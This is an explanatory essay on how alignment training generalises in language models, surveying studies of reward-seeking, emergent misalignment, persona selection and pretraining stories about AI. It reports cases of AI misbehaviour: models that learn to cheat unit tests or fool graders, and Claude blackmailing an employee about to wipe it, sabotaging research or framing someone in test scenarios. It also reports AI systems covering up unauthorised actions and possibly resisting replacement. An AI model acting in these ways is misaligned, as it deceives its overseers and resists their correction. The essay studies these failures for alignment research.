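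Some evidence suggests that changing the reward works as intended. In a comparison drawing on 318 training runs, *Beam Model Technical Report* finds that changes to the reward function accurately predict the suppression of misbehaviour. But suppressing a behaviour may leave its motive in place. A reward-seeking model that loses reward for lying in coding tasks may learn only that graders now check for lies there. Højmark and colleagues cite preliminary support for this from earlier work by some of the same researchers, where training against deception generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders.

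A perfectly accurate grader would no longer reward one goal more than the other, but it wouldn't reverse a preference the model had already learned. To lower the weight of reward-seeking, developers need cases in which it earns less reward than the intended goal.

Pleasing the grader and doing what the developers want call for different answers wherever a model is wrong about what will earn reward. Suppose a model has learned that only passing the unit tests counts. Developers could collect solutions that pass the tests by cheating, have careful reviewers compare them with honest attempts that fail, and reward the honest ones. On these comparisons, "pass the tests" and "do what the developers want" give opposite answers. If the two goals start with even odds and the reviewers are right 75% of the time, an ideal learner would need about 13 comparisons to reach odds of a thousand to one in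 favor of the intended goal. Any number of ordinary coding tasks might leave the odds unchanged.

Developers could use contrastive documents to create such cases deliberately. They could teach a model that the grader rewards finishing at all costs, then reward it for keeping its promise. A reward-seeking model would break the promise and lose reward. However, it could then correct its belief about the grader and behave like an honest model again. Repeating this might also teach models to distrust invented documents, and developers would then lose a way of measuring reward-seeking.

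## Whether a little training sets how a model behaves everywhere

Habits other than seeking reward can also spread from one training environment to others. If later training selects a character that the model learned in pretraining, as Anthropic proposes, a few examples could determine how the model behaves in situations nobody labelled, whether that behavior is good or bad.

### From insecure code to hostility

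In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained language models to write code with security flaws. The models then gave toxic and harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect known as *emergent misalignment*. According to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Training on secure code did not cause it, and neither did training on insecure code written for an educational purpose. The educational examples are the more informative control because they also contained insecure code but differed in the apparent reason for writing it.

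Anthropic explains this by asking what sort of character would give each response in the training data. Suppose a model gives 98% of its weight to a well-meaning assistant who writes insecure code 1% of the time, and 2% to a malicious one who does so half the time. After one example of insecure code, the two have about equal weight, and after a second, the malicious assistant has 98%. If the user has asked for insecure code to show to a class, both assistants would supply it, so the weights hardly change.

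The same reasoning applies to cases without misbehaviour. Models trained to use archaic bird names also gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the 1880s. Anthropic credits the idea to Andreas and the pseudonymous writer janus in 2022, Hubinger and colleagues and Shanahan and colleagues in 2023, and Byrnes and nostalgebraist more recently.

Some evidence comes from inside the networks. In a GPT-4o study described by Anthropic, a pattern of internal activity became stronger in emergently misaligned versions of the model. Researchers could increase or reduce the misbehaviour by strengthening or weakening this pattern, which also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted directions for character traits from early checkpoints of a base model and found that they still steered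 the finished chatbot. It concludes that "Pretraining sets the persona; post-training only tunes its volume". The steering result shows that the early directions remain usable after later training, but it doesn't by itself show that later training works mainly by adjusting them.

Betley and colleagues' data would also have fitted a narrower lesson, which is to write insecure code but behave well otherwise. Few people in human text are like that, so a learner that weights characters by how often they occur would give this one little weight. The narrow lesson also needs an extra condition for where the bad behaviour stops. For both reasons, the broad lesson may be easier to learn, though neither shows how much easier. The subtitle of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* suggests a different explanation, that narrow training erodes the model's earlier safety training. If so, we still need to explain why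 training on secure code did not do the same damage. Both explanations could be right if insecure code selects the characters that safety training had suppressed.

Training a model to behave badly on one topic can do as much damage outside that topic as within it. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, trained an OpenAI model to give bad medical advice. Its score fell by 0.35 on HealthBench, a test of medical answers scored from 0 to 1, by 0.36 on a general test of misaligned answers, and by 0.46 on a set of alignment questions.

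### Learning to refuse blackmail by giving advice

Good behaviour can spread in the same way, although the choice of examples matters a lot. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested Claude as an agent in scenarios where it could serve its goals by acting unethically. In one, it reads emails showing that the employee about to wipe it is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. In the others, it could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

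Anthropic had trained Claude 4 to be harmless almost entirely through ordinary conversations without tools. Kutasov and colleagues think that in the test it relied on what it had learned in pretraining about AIs in dramatic stories. Their explanation is supported by the fact that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Apparently some of its good behaviour was specific to the character called Claude.

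They then compared several sets of training examples. The rates below are averages over the three scenarios.

| Training examples | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None of the sets below | 0 | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with more reasoning about ethics in the responses | 29 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
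| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The second row is surprising because about 10,000 examples of resisting almost the same temptation had little effect. For the third row, the researchers told the model writing the responses to consider its ethical obligations, then removed that instruction before training. The advice in the last row was much less like the test, since the user faced the dilemma and Claude only discussed it. Training on that advice took one twenty-eighth as many tokens as training on the largest set and matched its result.

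A bare refusal fits several candidate goals, including "turn down this kind of bait" and "be honest and accept oversight". Goals that lead to the same action usually involve different reasons for it, so a response that includes the reasons can be a disambiguating example when the action alone can't. This may be why it mattered so much that, when the advice was prepared, Claude rewrote each response with the relevant part of its *constitution* in view. The constitution is a document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should act and why. Without the rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

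Kutasov and colleagues also ran an automated audit that covered many other kinds of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas like the test did not improve audit results, while the model trained on advice did best overall. Anthropic's released models show a similar difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on dilemmas like the test and almost never blackmailed anyone in it, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training, so its low blackmail rate was a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

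Three million tokens is small by pretraining standards, but it is about four times as much text as the 1,000 examples that trained LIMA. People supplied the constitution and the instructions for the process, and Claude generated the prompts and responses. Claude's world model reduced the need for reward data, because Claude could work out what a general principle implied for a copyright dispute without anyone labelling the answer. However, a mistake in Claude's understanding of the constitution could appear in thousands of examples.

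Kutasov and colleagues also trained a base model on texts about the constitution and fictional stories about admirable AIs, then gave it a small amount of ordinary conversational training. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Even 14 million tokens of stories alone reduced misbehaviour significantly, though the stories weren't about blackmail. In another test, adding about 12,000 stories in which characters handled criticism and difficult conversations well cut misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers don't know whether the stories' emphasis on mental health mattered or whether any stories about kind AIs would have worked.

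These texts, like the documents that gave two models different reasons for the same cheese preferences, resemble world data but contain the designers' view of how an AI should behave. Li and colleagues report that their documents also substantially reduced misbehaviour such as blackmail. When Kutasov and colleagues rewrote their documents as questions and answers, models learned the contents less well. They suggest that a model usually learns facts from documents, while a conversation full of new claims might teach it that the assistant makes things up.

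### Rewarding good conduct in one field

Jagadeesh and colleagues got broad effects by training with rewards rather than written examples. They replaced 5% of a model's ordinary reinforcement learning data with difficult conversations, and rewarded responses for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. They trained a second model on ordinary data alone, using the same amount of computing power. The first model did better on 44 of 53 tests built independently by others, and was 9.1 percentage points better on average across all 53. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant.

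A stricter version limited the special conversations to health. That model did better on 17 of 19 tests. The most striking gain was on coding tasks that it could pass only by cheating, where its score for avoiding cheating rose from 13.6% to 40%. Something learned from the health conversations therefore carried over to programming, though the model still failed most of the time.

The researchers also trained the model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the chosen traits. Scores didn't improve significantly on any of the ten tests used for this comparison, whereas the original rewards significantly improved scores on seven. The model therefore needed the designers' verdicts on how to handle difficult situations, as well as exposure to them.

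Rewarding good conduct may also protect a model against later harmful training. Training on bad medical advice still reduced the rewarded model's HealthBench score by 0.31, but its scores on the general test and the alignment questions fell by only 0.08 and 0.07. The comparison model had not gone through any reinforcement learning, so Jagadeesh and colleagues can't rule out that large amounts of ordinary reinforcement learning would have had the same effect.

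### Stories about AI in the pretraining data

If models learn what an AI is like from text, then changing the text should change the model. Tice and colleagues tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. One model was trained on ordinary text. For another, they removed most discussion of AI, replacing about 9% of the pretraining data. Two more models were also trained on invented documents, which made up about 1% of midtraining. These documents showed AIs facing a temptation and choosing well for one model, and choosing badly for the other. All the models then had to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in 4,174 scenarios. Changing the pretraining data cut misaligned answers from 45% to 9%.

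All four models then went through the same later training. Without a system prompt, the model trained on text about bad AIs chose the misaligned action 60% of the time, the ordinary model 46% and the model trained on text about good AIs 35%. The gap between the last two had shrunk from 36 percentage points to 11.

Tice and colleagues trained the finished models on another 120 million tokens of multiple-choice and programming questions unrelated to ethics. The ordinary model and the one trained on text about bad AIs returned to about the misalignment rates they had before later training. The other two became better behaved. Pretraining seems to have set a level of behaviour that the models drifted towards when no training pushed them away from it.

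It is less clear that the documents taught anything general. Tice and colleagues wrote them from 2,671 of the test scenarios, with an average of 123 good documents for each. They held back the other 1,503 scenarios to check for wider effects, but those used the same two-choice format. They also removed most ordinary discussion of AI from the training data of the model with good examples, so it is harder to tell how much the examples did by themselves. Removing such text could also do harm, since a model that has never read about cheating on a test may misunderstand what it means when developers reward it for cheating.

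In a 2023 forerunner of this work, Korbak and colleagues handled bad text differently, keeping it in the pretraining data but marking it with control sequences, tags that show a model what kind of text it is reading. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), which Korbak also worked on, tested the effect of Tice and colleagues' documents on a model the size of o4-mini. One copy trained on 340 million tokens about good AIs, another on the same amount about bad ones, and a third on neither. All three then learned to reason by training on mathematics, coding and similar tasks, with no safety training.

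The three copies ranked in the expected order on Tice and colleagues' own questions, with smaller differences. On more realistic tests of conversation, the copy trained on text about good AIs and the copy trained on text about bad AIs usually scored about the same, and both scored at least as well as the copy trained on neither. The copy with bad examples did better on one test of concern for people's long-term welfare, while the copy with good examples was less prone to blackmail. The three copies' average scores on tests in which the model acted as an agent did not differ significantly.

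OpenAI suggests that documents about AIs, whether good or bad, might help a model notice ethical problems and so learn good behaviour faster from later rewards. It also says 340 million tokens may have been too few. Kutasov and colleagues got large effects with far less text, so the amount alone probably doesn't explain the difference. Their documents described one named character in detail, with reasons for its choices, whereas Tice and colleagues' documents described many AIs in particular predicaments.

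The later training differed too. Kutasov and colleagues report that the effects of their documents lasted through reinforcement learning, but their environments rewarded harmlessness, which the documents also encouraged. OpenAI's test was harder because it rewarded solving mathematics problems, which does not specifically reinforce a character described in a model's training documents.

### Why some lessons stay narrow

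Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic's interpretability team was less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The update also mentions that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take.

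The earlier experiments are consistent with this. Training on plain refusals in dilemmas like those in the test had little effect, which is a clear case of poor generalisation. The advice that worked better came from trying many versions of the data and keeping those that did well on a test unlike the training examples. Developers who can't measure behaviour in situations far from the training examples can't tell whether their version generalises well.

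How far a lesson spreads also depends on where in the network the training makes its changes. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) trained five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to adopt particular characters. It found that how often a character appeared in unfamiliar cases often followed a regular rule,

z(rate in unfamiliar cases) = a + b × z(rate in cases like the training data),

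where z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. Suppose a is −1. A character that appears in half of the familiar cases then appears in 16% of the unfamiliar ones, whatever the slope b is. If it appears in 98% of the familiar cases, it appears in about half of the unfamiliar ones when b is 0.5, and in about 85% when b is 1.

For an unsafe character, the slope was steeper when the researchers changed only a few early layers of the network than when they changed only later ones. Two models could therefore behave equally badly on familiar cases but very differently elsewhere. The number of labels can't predict this difference, which comes from how the network learned from them.

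Unwanted traits can also spread from examples that don't visibly show them. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied habits of Google's Gemini that included confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived scenario. Gemini had learned these largely from responses written by another model, its teacher, for it to imitate. Removing the responses that showed an unwanted trait often reduced that trait surprisingly little. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the responses removed both the date confusion and the blackmail, but deleting the prompts did not.

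This result may mean that the rest of the first teacher's responses still gave evidence of its character, but a few responses from a different character outweighed them. Engels and Nanda don't know which features of the data carry the traits. They list persona selection as one of seven possible explanations; another is that the filters miss very mild examples. Whatever the cause, designers can't assume that a small dataset teaches only what they can see in it.

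### A familiar character or the intended goal

Broad transfer is evidence that a model has learned something more general than a list of cases, but it could have learned any of several such things. It might have the intended goal, or it might be playing a conscientious professional, who would also refuse to blackmail anyone and give careful medical advice. It might also be seeking reward, which could raise its results on all these tests. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating.

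Jagadeesh and colleagues compared alignment test results across OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5. If a single character controlled all of a model's conduct, a model that did well on one test should usually do well on the others. The average correlation between tests was only 0.107, where 1 would mean that two tests ranked the models identically. That was more than chance would produce, and a single common factor accounted for 28% of the variation. Noise in the tests would lower both figures, but they still fit a set of loosely connected habits better than a single character.

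A model can also learn about a character without fully becoming it. After training on the constitution, Kutasov and colleagues' models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and when asked what they themselves think. The gap remained in Claude Opus 4.5. A model that describes Claude's values accurately may therefore be drawing on its world model rather than reporting its own values. Heavy reinforcement learning could weaken the model's link to the character further because, as *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* argues, it doesn't build skills the way a person with the character's traits would acquire them.

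Even perfect selection can only choose among characters that the model can represent. Anthropic points out that designers want an AI to have some traits that seldom appear in fiction, such as being comfortable with shutdown, working well with many copies of itself and not minding a lack of lasting memory. A few labels can select honesty because honest people appear throughout human text. Text contains far fewer examples of people calmly accepting their own replacement, so a model that extrapolates from an admirable human character might resist being replaced. Designers have to supply such traits through documents or rewards, then test them in situations where a good person and a good AI would act differently.
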